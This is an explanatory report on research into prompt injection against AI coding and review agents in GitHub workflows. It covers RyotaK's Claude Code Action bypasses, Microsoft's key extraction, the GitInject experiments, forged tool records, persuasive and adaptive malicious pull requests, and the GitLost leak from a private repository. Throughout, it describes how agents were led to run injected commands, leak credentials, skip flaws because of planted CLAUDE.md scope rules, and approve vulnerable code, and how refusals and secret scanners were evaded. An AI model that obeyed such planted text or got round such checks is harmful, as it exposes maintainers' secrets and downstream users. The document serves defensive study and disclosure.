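Claude Code Action's main protection against strangers is that they normally can't trigger it. In January 2026 a researcher at GMO Flatt Security found a way around this. RyotaK (2026) explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the action checked whether the account that triggered it could write to the repository, but skipped this check for all GitHub Apps, which are automated accounts that developers register.

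This was unsafe because an app can open an issue on any public repository, even one whose maintainers have not installed it. An attacker could therefore register an app, install it on their own repository and use it to open an issue on the target. One of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a human, but the mode for automated jobs did not.

RyotaK worked through the consequences using Anthropic's own triage workflow for the Claude Code repository. The malicious issue's description looked like an error message, as in the attack on Cline. Claude took it to mean that reading the issue had failed, and tried to recover by running the commands in the text. It then copied its environment variables into the issue with a tool it was allowed to use for triage.

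Two of those variables let a workflow prove its identity to outside services. Anthropic's server exchanges this proof for a token that can change the repository's code and its workflow files. An attacker who copied the variables could get the same token, and with it far more access than one would expect from the triage workflow's own permissions.

Anthropic used a similar workflow on Claude Code Action's own repository. An attacker could have changed the action's code there and reached every project that runs it. Anthropic fixed the permission check on 16 January, four days after RyotaK reported it.

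A second problem took longer. Anthropic's published example of a triage workflow set `allowed_non_write_users` to accept everyone, and many projects had copied it. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky but suggested that it could suit a workflow that may only write to issues. RyotaK showed how an outsider could turn that small permission into control of the repository, if the project also used the standard workflow that answers when a trusted user mentions Claude:

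1. The outsider opens an issue that tricks the triage agent into including its repository token in the summary of its run, which anyone can read.
2. They wait for a trusted user to mention Claude in an issue, and use the token to edit that issue before Claude reads it.
3. Claude takes the edited text for the trusted user's request and gives away the variables that lead to full write access.

Anthropic stopped publishing the summaries by default and made the action ignore text that someone edits after the workflow has started. It also replaced the command for viewing an issue with one that accepts only an issue number. The standard command also accepts a web address, so an agent could send a secret to an attacker's server by including it in the address. RyotaK says these problems were fixed as of version 1.0.94 of the action.

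RyotaK had reported the example workflow on 17 January. The unauthorised Cline release followed on 17 February, and RyotaK lists it as the exploitation of a similar misconfiguration. Fixes and new bypasses continued until April. By June, RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands, and recommended not opening these workflows to strangers at all. That seems right, since each workflow holds at least the key to the model.

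### The file reader outside the sandbox

One change made after RyotaK's reports removes credentials from the environment of the programs that Claude Code starts. The action turns this on automatically for workflows that outsiders can trigger. It can also run shell commands in Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox that gives a program a restricted view of the machine. Microsoft considers this a solid defence for the shell.

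But Claude Code's separate tool for reading files ran outside the sandbox, in the main agent program, which still held the Anthropic key. In a laboratory test in April 2026, with the protection for shell commands switched on, Microsoft's researchers got Claude to open the file in which Linux shows that program's environment variables with this tool, and the file contained the full key.

Microsoft's prompt also had to get past the model's refusals and GitHub's secret scanner. It presented the task as a compliance review and asked for the key without its first few characters. Microsoft thinks Claude would very probably have refused to print something that looked like a key. The scanner missed the shortened key because it only blanks out strings that match known formats. The missing characters are the same in every key of this type, so an attacker could put them back.

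Depending on the workflow, the agent might be able to leak its credentials by posting a comment, contacting a website or writing to a public log.

The flaw was hard to find. Microsoft's researchers started looking after seeing injection attempts in public repositories, including the attack on the documentation project. They first gave an AI model access to a running test workflow, but an hour of automated analysis found nothing. They found it after giving a model the code of the action and its underlying library, and directing the model's work. An attacker could have done the same, since other people can get that code.

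Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by making the reading tool reject some sensitive system files. This closed the route Microsoft had found, but the key stayed in the main program, so its safety still depended on Anthropic having thought of every other tool that could reach it.

### Bounties without advisories

Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500 for the attacks that Guan published in April. None of the companies had issued a public advisory or a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many security tools rely on both to warn people that they are running unsafe software.

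Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Pinning means naming one exact version of an action, a sensible precaution against supply-chain attacks because it stops anyone from slipping changed code into the workflow. But it also keeps out fixes until a maintainer updates the version. A maintainer who hasn't heard of a flaw has little reason to do that, so the people most at risk of missing the fix may include some of the more careful ones.

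Copilot's coding agent is different because it runs on GitHub's infrastructure, where GitHub can change it for everyone at once. An advisory would still have helped people who wanted to know whether someone had already attacked them. Guan advises checking old issues assigned to Copilot for hidden comments, which few teams would think to do unprompted.

The companies did not answer Lyons's questions, but they had replied to Guan. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It updated the documentation to say that people should use the action only on trusted pull requests, and recommended requiring a maintainer's approval before workflows run for outside contributors.

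The argument is reasonable, because a product can have limits and a company can ask people to respect them. But a note in the documentation mostly reaches people who are installing the product, and existing users needed the warning too. The $100 payment is also hard to reconcile with the rating, since Anthropic paid RyotaK $4,800 in total for flaws that it rated 7.8. Anthropic perhaps paid less here because it had never promised that the review action would resist this kind of attack.

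GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that posed no significant security risk, and said it could not reproduce the attack. Guan then sent GitHub the relevant Copilot code, a filter meant to keep these credentials away from shell commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid for it. It described the exposure as an architectural limitation it had already identified, and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

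Anthropic and Google were more open about a later set of flaws. In August 2026 the company Novee Security presented new attacks on the default workflows in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Anthropic assigned a CVE number after several rounds of patches, and that Google gave its flaw the maximum severity of 10. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* lists the affected versions as Claude Code before 2.1.163, Gemini CLI before 0.39.1 and Google's packaged action before 0.1.22. A team that had updated Claude Code only far enough to get the fix for Microsoft's finding was therefore still vulnerable, but could now find this out by checking its version against the list.

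The attack on Claude Code again used a destination that the defences allowed. Anthropic had approved web requests to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the attack used them to secretly send out stolen data. In Google's tool, a crafted settings file could run commands before the sandbox started. With OpenAI's tool, an attacker could get one stage of a workflow to write instructions into AGENTS.md, which a later stage would load as guidance. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted, but other projects with the same design may still be exposed.

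Elad Meged, who led Novee's work, thinks that paying for each bypass separately gives a misleading picture of progress. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says that each of Anthropic's patches closed the reported hole but also showed where to look next. A company can pay generously every time and treat every report as closed while the underlying exposure remains. Meged doesn't accuse Anthropic of carelessness and thinks it was right to pay.

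In Claude Code, Anthropic blocked a command, then the public summaries, then a set of system files, but researchers kept finding another way to the same credentials. Meged says the attacks also became harder to detect with each round. Google changed its rules for what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, even though the change could break existing workflows.

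## Review agents steered into missing a flaw: the GitInject experiments

An attacker can benefit without stealing anything by making a review agent miss a flaw in a pull request, since a maintainer may then merge the change and pass the flaw on to everyone who uses the software. Making an agent return a false judgement is called verdict manipulation. Maintainers may find it harder to notice than a leaked key, because the result looks like an ordinary review that found nothing serious.

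In 2026 Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a framework for attacking real workflows, and used it to test both verdict manipulation and credential theft. Review agents often ignored an outsider's orders in a pull request's description but obeyed the same orders when they appeared in an instruction file that the pull request added.

### Live tests on throwaway repositories

For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository, installs a workflow with its secrets, and opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any other project. GitInject then checks the results on GitHub, for example whether a comment contains a token, and deletes the repository. These checks can't show whether a review missed a flaw, so Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged those reviews and the researchers read every verdict.

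The team tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each attack five times per model. Each company's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. Cline's agent, running GPT-4o-mini, listed its owner's private repositories when an outsider asked for them in an issue.

Earlier test suites for agent security simulate the agent's tools. When the model asks to run a command, the test program returns an invented result. This is faster than running a real workflow, which takes one or two minutes, but it can give the wrong answer. Isbarov and colleagues compared three such suites with their own live runs over 69 attack channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task. In the live runs, 14 of the 69 channels worked. AgentDojo missed ten of those 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them.

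The simulators missed these attacks because they lacked details of a real runner. For instance, GitHub's standard step for fetching code saves a working repository token in a settings file on the runner, where an agent can read it. The file doesn't exist in a simulation, so the test records a failed attack even if the model did everything the attacker wanted. AgentDojo also wrongly predicted success in eight cases where a real sandbox or network restriction blocked the attack.

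The researchers built the comparison largely around attacks that depend on such details, so 71.4% is not AgentDojo's general error rate. They also note that the three suites were not designed for this setting. But a team that used one of them to check a GitHub workflow could easily be falsely reassured.

Live runs also ruled out an attack that had looked serious. One idea the team got from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was to hide instructions in the error message of a failing test. An agent that repairs failed builds would read the message and move the label of a published release to code that nobody had reviewed. This worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's fork because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks for.

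### Guidance that arrives with the change

Before a review, the workflow usually copies the proposed version of the project to the runner for the agent to read. The agent's program then looks for an instruction file and loads it. Maintainers use these files to explain a project's conventions, and an agent is supposed to follow them. But a pull request can add or change the file, and the copy on the runner includes that change. An outsider can therefore write the instructions for the review of their own code, even though no one has merged them.

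All three major coding agents worked this way in the tests. Google's Gemini CLI loaded GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, OpenAI's Codex loaded AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's action instructed Claude to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. The table shows how many attacks succeeded through each route. The two attacks through these files were stealing a credential and suppressing a security finding.

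| Model | Attacks that worked through the text of a pull request or issue | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
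| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their companies, resisted both file attacks. This is encouraging, but both attacks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested. Two attacks are also too few to establish a trend, so a team can't assume that its next model upgrade will solve the problem.

The two columns include somewhat different attacks, so Isbarov and colleagues also tested identical text in the file and in the description. The file attacks had worked on seven models, which gave 14 comparisons. In ten, the text worked only from the file. The team then had Claude Opus 4.8 reword two of the attacks ten times each and tried the new versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked from the file, and none worked from the description.

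Whether an attacker could steal Google's model key also depended on the route the instructions took. As in the thefts that Fendley and colleagues demonstrated, the attacker had to recover the key from Gemini CLI's main program. Instructions for doing this succeeded in every run, on all three Gemini models, when they came through GEMINI.md, but failed in every run when they came through the pull request's description.

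Model makers have trained models to resist instructions in a description, and this training seems to have worked fairly well. It doesn't help much when the program around the model presents the attacker's text as the maintainers' own, because the model cannot determine who wrote the file.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, found a similar effect in a different setting, where a coding agent works with a service that an attacker controls. They gave GPT-5.4-mini the same malicious text in three places. It obeyed 8.9% of the time when the text was in a static debugging file, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when the service returned it as an error report on something the agent had just done. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. Both models rarely obeyed text in an ordinary file here, so obedience probably depends on the role the text seems to play in the agent's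 work.

Agents also load settings from a project, which can be more dangerous than written guidance because the program acts on them directly. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes flaws in Claude Code that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026. A malicious repository could include settings that ran shell commands when Claude Code started, before it asked the user whether to trust the project. Another setting could send the agent's traffic, including its authentication tokens, to an attacker's server. Anthropic fixed both flaws.

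A program can ask for confirmation before it applies settings like these. Instruction files are harder to secure, because the agent needs to know a project's conventions, and they are useless if it is free to ignore them.

### A flaw placed outside the reviewer's scope

The verdict attack used a pull request that added a security module to a web application. The module protects against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website submits a form in a visitor's name. To prevent this, the application puts a secret token in each genuine form and checks it when the form comes back.

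The module compared the two tokens with Python's ordinary equality operator. This operator can stop at the first character that differs, so a guess with more correct characters at the start may take slightly longer to reject. Someone who measures these delays could work out the token piece by piece. Python has a function that prevents this by taking the same time wherever the tokens differ. In a code comment, the attacker falsely claimed that the module's comparison already worked this way.

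The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file with a section on the scope of reviews. There the attacker wrote that the reviewer should not flag comparison operators in security code because a separate security team reviewed those modules. Claude flagged the unsafe comparison when the file was absent. When the attack worked, Claude commented that the module handled token comparisons appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the flaw in all five runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 was never misled.

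The false instruction is believable because many organisations divide reviews between teams. A human reviewer might accept it from a colleague, but would be more likely than an agent to notice that the rule was in the same pull request as the code it exempted.

Taking away the agent's shell does not prevent this attack, because the agent only has to read the change and post a comment, as any reviewer must. Restricting tools can stop an agent from doing something harmful, but here the harm is a warning that the agent left out. Removing the agent's power to merge helps only partly, since a maintainer may still merge the change because of the misleading review. Requiring a human reviewer helps only if they examine the code themselves.

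### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several protections against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the protected agents five ordinary review tasks to see how each protection affected ordinary reviewing. In one of the nine attacks, the attacker tries to run up the project's bill by filling the pull request description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asking for a very long answer. With Claude Opus 4.7, this cost the owner about $1.11 per pull request.

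| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Which attacks remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | All |
| Don't save the repository token on the runner | 5 | 6 | Four verdict attacks, theft of the Gemini key, billing attack |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | Four verdict attacks, billing attack |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 | 3 | Two attacks through the description, billing attack |
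| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | All |
| Token setting, restricted tools and Markdown removal | 4 | 2 | Verdict attack through the description, billing attack |
| Review only trusted authors' changes | 4 | 0 | None |
| All of the above except advice-only | 3 | 0 | None |

The token setting is a single line, `persist-credentials: false`, in the step that fetches the code. It cut successful attacks from nine to six without affecting any of the ordinary tasks, so there is little reason to leave it out, even in workflows without an agent. It can't protect the Gemini key, because the agent's program needs that key.

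For projects that want automatic review of outsiders' changes, the researchers recommend combining this setting with restricted tools and the removal of Markdown files. Two attacks still work against this combination. One is the billing attack, because the model has to read the description before it can reject it. The other is a verdict attack in which the description contains a fake notice from an internal audit. The verdict attack worked only on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, so it may be less of a risk for projects with newer models.

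Removing Markdown files is a rather crude defence, because the agent can then no longer review changes to the documentation, which is mostly written in Markdown. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from another kind of file, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test these routes, but a Markdown filter would miss them. Ideally a workflow would ignore every configuration file from an untrusted branch, but the agent's developer decides which files count as configuration, and new releases keep adding more.

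Limiting the agent to reviewing changes from trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, because they all came from outsiders. But outsiders then lose the review that the project wanted to offer them. The restriction also doesn't protect against a harmful instruction file that somebody has already merged.

### How far the results reach

Five runs per attack is a small sample. On a 95% confidence interval, an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, and one that worked all five times could have a rate as low as 57%. The successes through instruction files are more convincing than these intervals suggest, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because they held up under rewording. The failures deserve more caution, because an attacker can try far more than five times.

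For the tests, the researchers changed one trigger in Google's sample workflow to `pull_request_target` so that the agent could get its key. Google documents this option with a security warning. The finding that the key can be stolen therefore applies to projects that use the same trigger.

The Claude and Codex review workflows kept the plain `pull_request` event, so GitHub's limits on forks and the two actions' default settings would normally stop an outsider from using these attacks on a public project. The results describe what can happen once an outsider's pull request starts the agent. The study excludes projects where a maintainer must approve each run.

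The problem extends beyond GitHub. The team wrote Claude Code workflows for GitLab, another code-hosting platform, and for Hugging Face. Both file attacks worked in all five runs on both platforms. On Hugging Face, the agent also leaked a token in all five runs when the instruction came through the description, which never happened on GitHub or GitLab. The researchers suspect the Hugging Face agent does not separate the two routes, but they didn't confirm it.

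The researchers reported their confirmed attacks to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and gave the companies time to respond before publishing, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

### Forged records instead of orders

An attacker can also mislead a review agent without giving it any instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks in which the agent keeps to its user's task but works from forged information.

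In one demonstration, a developer asks an agent to review a pull request and merge it if the code is sound. The agent normally uses one tool to read the description and another to fetch the code. The attacker writes a description containing a fake record of the second tool call, which appears to return a harmless change. Since the model receives the description and the record of its tool calls as one text, it can mistake the fake record for a real one. It then reviews the harmless change and merges the malicious one without fetching the real code. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all did this.

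The agents asked the developer to confirm the merge, as they do by default before running a command. But their explanation relied on the forged record, so the merge looked safe. To find the problem, the developer would have had to read the code in the pull request, the job they had delegated to the agents.

In a related attack, an outsider comments on an issue and includes text that looks like a separate comment in which a maintainer recommends a command. A developer who has told the agent to apply only the maintainers' fixes may then get the attacker's command instead.

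To forge a tool record, the attacker needs to know how the agent marks its tool calls. Choi and colleagues had to extract these markers from the models with jailbreaks, which won't always work. But the imitation doesn't have to be exact. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on structured data such as emails and issue comments. Forged entries misled the models in 31% to 43% of cases, even though a conventional program would have treated the attacker's punctuation as plain text. Replacing the expected quotation marks with dollar signs still worked on GPT-5.2 in 38.8% of cases.

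Defences against injected instructions did little to stop forged data. The team added its attacks to AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as email and banking, and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2. Forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary injected instructions. A filter trained to recognise prompt injection caught none of the 108 forgeries. AgentDojo's use of simulated tools matters less here than in the GitInject comparison, because these attacks depend mainly on how the model reads its input.

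Strict tracking of where each piece of data came from was the only defence that stopped every forgery, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Adding random characters to the names of data fields, so that an attacker can't predict them, interfered much less with ordinary tasks but let 28.7% of the attacks through. A simpler partial remedy may work for code review. The program around the model has a record of which tools it has actually run, so it could refuse to merge a change that the agent has never fetched.

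### Persuasive descriptions

Some pull request descriptions mislead review agents through persuasive argument alone. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, took 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 projects and wrote pull requests that undid the fixes. In tests first published in March 2026, they submitted these to Claude Code and CodeRabbit, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents rejected 29 of the 33 when the description was neutral.

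Stock claims, such as saying that an expert had written the code, made almost no difference and sometimes aroused suspicion. The researchers then had a language model write an argument for each change and revise it after every rejection, up to ten times. The agents eventually approved 32 of the 33 changes. They had also approved four of these with a neutral description, so the arguments overturned 28 of the 29 rejections.

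One description contained a "formal proof" that nobody could use the change to get around the project's access controls. Claude Code rated the change's security ten out of ten. A cruder trick worked on CodeRabbit, whose reviews showed which searches it had run, including one for a function that makes text safe to display. The attacker put the function's name in a comment just above the unsafe line. CodeRabbit found the name in its search and dropped its objection.

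Attackers can rehearse on a private copy of the project until they get an approval, and the maintainers see only the final version. Luck alone doesn't explain these approvals, because when the researchers repeated the reviews that had ended in approval, Claude Code approved again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

Removing the description, commit message and code comments before the review restored all 28 rejections. This is a promising defence for security checks, but a reviewer who doesn't know what a change is for will find it harder to judge whether it works as intended.

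Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, tested which arguments best mislead review agents. In June they ran eight agents on about 1,000 pull requests, combining each vulnerability with different descriptions while leaving the code unchanged. The agents were most easily misled by claims they couldn't check, such as that someone had already approved the change or that another program required it. They were better at catching claims that the code contradicted, such as references to tests that didn't exist.

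The most effective description against the model GLM-5 falsely claimed that the change had already been approved. When GLM-5 let a change through because of this claim, it rejected the same code under other descriptions more than 80% of the time. It could evidently detect most of these flaws, but the claim of approval led it to let them through.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the hardest to mislead. Melo and colleagues kept only pull requests that had fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano in a first round, so the cases were relatively difficult. This selection also makes Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano look worse than they would on an ordinary sample.

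There is less evidence about human reviewers. Alexopoulos and colleagues did not test people, but they expect the generated descriptions would make human reviewers suspicious. Melo and colleagues cite a 2020 eye-tracking study in which people read a patch differently when it was labelled as machine-written. They also cite a 2024 case in which a reviewer worried that a change could leak sensitive data, and the developer got the concern dismissed by saying the design was deliberate. People can be persuaded too, but these studies don't show whether they would approve the same malicious changes as an agent. An attacker would at least find it harder to rehearse against a human maintainer, who would probably notice the repeated attempts.

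### Code revised until the reviewer approves

Newer agents are much harder to persuade with words alone. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in October on 159 known vulnerabilities, allowing the attacker five rounds of review. One attack, which revised the pull request description after each rejection, succeeded in 8.2% of cases against Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.3% against GPT-5.5.

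This is far below the 32 of 33 in the earlier study. Better models probably explain much of the drop, and the reviewers also had strict instructions to inspect every part of a change for themselves. The limit of five rounds probably mattered less, since every success against Claude Code in the earlier study came within four revisions.

Gong and colleagues then let the attacker revise the code but not the description. The attacking agent, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 5, had a working exploit for each vulnerability. After a rejection, it fixed the problems the reviewer had flagged and checked that some version of the exploit still worked. The attack succeeded in 20.8% of cases against Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% against GPT-5.5. When the attacker could also edit the description and reply to comments, the rate against Claude Sonnet 5 rose to 44%.

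One of the projects was a package that serves files from a chosen folder. The reviewer noticed that a faulty check let visitors reach neighbouring folders and asked for a proper check. The attacker added it, and the reviewer tested the fix and approved the change without establishing that the code was safe. The program still followed symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, so a visitor could use one to read files outside the folder.

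Detailed feedback made the attack easier. The success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 was 20.8% when the attacker saw the reviewer's full explanation and 11.9% when the attacker learned only that the reviewer had rejected the change. Gong and colleagues suggest withholding the details once a security problem appears. That would also make it harder for honest contributors to fix their mistakes, so it seems better suited to unknown contributors than to everyone on a project.

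Stricter reviews helped more. The researchers repeated the 33 attacks that had fooled Claude Sonnet 5, telling it to check whether each revision had removed the underlying security problem. It caught 23 of them, and the reviews cost about $52 in total instead of $12. The stricter reviews rejected none of the projects' genuine fixes for the same flaws. Claude Fable 5.1, given the original instructions, caught 18 of the 33 attacks.

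Claude Sonnet 5 still missed four of the 33 flawed changes when the researchers gave it a working exploit and told it to run the exploit before approving anything. In one of the four, the fix covered only web addresses that begin with HTTP. Claude noticed that other kinds of address still had the problem but approved the change anyway.

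## A task agent that could read private repositories: the GitLost case

A task agent has to take instructions, unlike a review agent, which can do its job without obeying anything in the pull request it reads. Those instructions often arrive as an issue, which anyone can write on a public project. In July 2026 the company Noma Security published an attack it named GitLost, in which one of its researchers used an issue in a public repository to get an agent to post the contents of a file from a private one.

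The agent ran on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub had designed assuming that outsiders would mislead its agents. The design tightly controlled what the agent could change, but the harm came from what it could read.

### Tasks written in plain English

Maintainers who use GitHub Agentic Workflows describe a job in English instead of writing a script. In the opening lines of a text file, they specify the event that starts the workflow, the agent's permissions and the kinds of change it may make. In the rest of the file, they explain the task, such as answering issues, finding out why a build failed or updating documentation. GitHub's software turns the file into a conventional workflow that runs an agent such as Copilot, Claude Code or Codex.

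GitHub began a preview of GitHub Agentic Workflows in February 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that the company opened the system to every repository on github.com, including those on free plans, on 28 October.

### How GitHub separates the agent from the step that writes

In an ordinary workflow, programs on the runner can often reach each other's credentials, which is how researchers took keys from Claude Code and Gemini CLI. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published in March, describes a design meant to prevent this. Its engineers assumed that an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, and would misuse the channels it was allowed to use. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a run goes roughly as follows:

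1. The workflow cleans up the text of the issue before the agent sees it. For example, it makes HTML tags harmless and removes links to unapproved sites.
2. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment on the runner, and can only read from GitHub. A firewall limits which sites it can contact. Separate programs outside the container hold the model key and the GitHub token.
3. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it submits a request to a component called Safe Outputs, which stores the request without carrying it out.
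4. After the agent has finished, the workflow checks the stored requests. Fixed rules limit the kinds of change and their number, and remove secrets. A second AI agent, which has no write access, looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy.
5. If the requests pass, a separate job with only the necessary permissions carries them out.

Under this design, even an attacker who fully controls the agent can't change the repository directly or read the model key from the agent's environment. Code in the container may still be able to use the model at the project's expense.

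GitHub acknowledges that the separate writing step doesn't help when maintainers supply a token with too much access. The protections also don't cover workflows where maintainers add direct write permissions or custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

### What the agent read and published

Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, devised the attack. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body, then posted a comment in reply. Its agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. Noma used its own repositories for the test, as Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes, so no outside organisation lost any data.

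The issue was written as a follow-up from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces it from Noma's public test files. The issue listed three unanswered items. The first was a change to the colour of the login page. The second was a question about what the README, the introductory file that most projects have, said in the public repository. The third, introduced with "additionally", was the same question about a private repository.

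The agent answered the questions in a comment that anyone could read. The private README contained only a title and a few words describing a developer's test. But the agent could presumably have copied source code or internal plans too, because its token's access wasn't limited to READMEs. The researchers also targeted a third repository, which had no README, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

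A stranger who opens an issue normally can't assign it, so Levi's claim that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait is true only if someone or something else assigns it. Levi says a GitHub automation did so in the test, while mcp.directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. Levi also found that the attack worked with other triggers. If a project starts its agent on every new issue, the issue doesn't need to be assigned.

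The attacker also had to know the private repository's name. That might not be hard to find out, since in the GitInject tests Cline's agent listed its owner's private repositories when an outsider asked.

### The token that allowed it

The workflow file granted read-only access to code, issues and pull requests, and allowed only a comment as output. These permissions apply to the token that GitHub creates for each run. That token can't read other private repositories, so the agent must have had a second one.

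Developers who examined the test concluded that the researchers had created a personal access token and given it to the agent. Such a token gives access through a person's account and can cover every repository that person can reach. The permissions in the workflow file don't restrict the token.

A maintainer could easily overlook such a token, because the workflow file doesn't have to mention it. According to GitHub's February 2026 guide to tokens, the agent's reading tools use the first token they find, checking for one named in the workflow, then a secret reserved for these tools, then a general-purpose secret, and finally the token created for the run. Anyone who can add a secret under one of the expected names can widen the agent's access without editing the workflow. A colleague who reviewed only the file would still see read-only permissions for a single repository.

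The reading tools in the test were also set to read-only, which prevented the agent from damaging the private repository but not from disclosing its contents.

### Why the checks let the comment through

The firewall did not stop the leak because the text left in a GitHub comment, which the workflow was supposed to post. The output rules allowed one comment, and the agent requested one. A secrets filter had nothing to remove because the README contained no passwords or keys. As mcp.directory points out, the output rules controlled which action the agent could take, but not whether the comment's text came from a private repository.

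The only remaining safeguard was the judgement of AI models. Levi says the agent's guardrails should have prevented the leak, but that repeated testing found a way around them. Adding the word "additionally" led the model to rework its answer instead of refusing. Expert Insights explains that the model refused the request when it was made alone but accepted it as a continuation of an existing task.

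The evidence that this one word mattered is weak. The published run shows that the attack can work, but not how often, or whether the same issue would have failed without the word. Models can also respond differently to the same text from one run to the next. The accounts disagree about which model was used. Expert Insights names Copilot, but the published workflow file specifies Claude Opus 4.6. They also disagree about what the word defeated. Levi says it changed the model's answer, while mcp.directory says it got past the second agent, which checks the output.

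The second agent was poorly placed to catch the leak anyway, because it sees the stored requests and the original prompt but not the live repositories. A few lines from a README don't look like a leaked secret, and the agent may have had no way to tell that they came from a private repository.

Another GitHub protection might have mattered more. On public repositories, the agent's reading tools hide content written by anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator, unless a maintainer changes the setting or approves a particular item. The test workflow included this filter, but the filter applies to what the agent fetches with its tools, and a workflow can also put an issue's text straight into the prompt. The researchers owned the repository, so they may also have posted the issue from an account that the filter trusted. In that case, the attack could be harder for a stranger than Noma's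 description suggests.

### How much was GitHub's fault

Several developers objected on the test issue that this wasn't a vulnerability in GitHub. One pointed out that the researchers had created the token, chosen to include private repositories and given it to an AI. GitHub's documentation tells maintainers to limit tokens to the repositories a task needs.

The attack would have failed if the agent had held only the token created for the run. The agent could then have read only its own repository and other public ones, so its comment would have contained only what a stranger could already see. GitLost therefore affects only agentic workflows in which the token can read private repositories, an outsider's text reaches the agent, and the outsider can see the reply.

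The researchers created these permissive conditions for the test. Their result shows what can happen to a team with the same configuration, but not how many teams have it.

GitHub's defaults also made the mistake easier. GitHub documents a setting that limits the agent's reading tools to the current repository, public repositories or a list of repositories. If a maintainer leaves the setting out, the tools can read everything the token covers. Limiting them to the current repository by default would be safer, and teams that need more access could still enable it.

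The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that the flaw can't be fixed in code. That may be true of prompt injection itself, but conventional code can stop a workflow that answers public issues from reading private repositories. In March, GitHub had promised further controls based on whether a repository is public or private and on who wrote the content.

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it and suggested a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web reported in July that GitHub hadn't added the note and hadn't answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Forkast reports that GitHub did update its documentation but issued no CVE number, security advisory or public statement. The two reports may describe different dates, and neither mentions a change to the code.

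No one is known to have used GitLost against a real organisation. An attack would leave a public comment, so a maintainer watching the issue could notice it, but by then the attacker could already have copied the text.

### Why teams supply broader tokens

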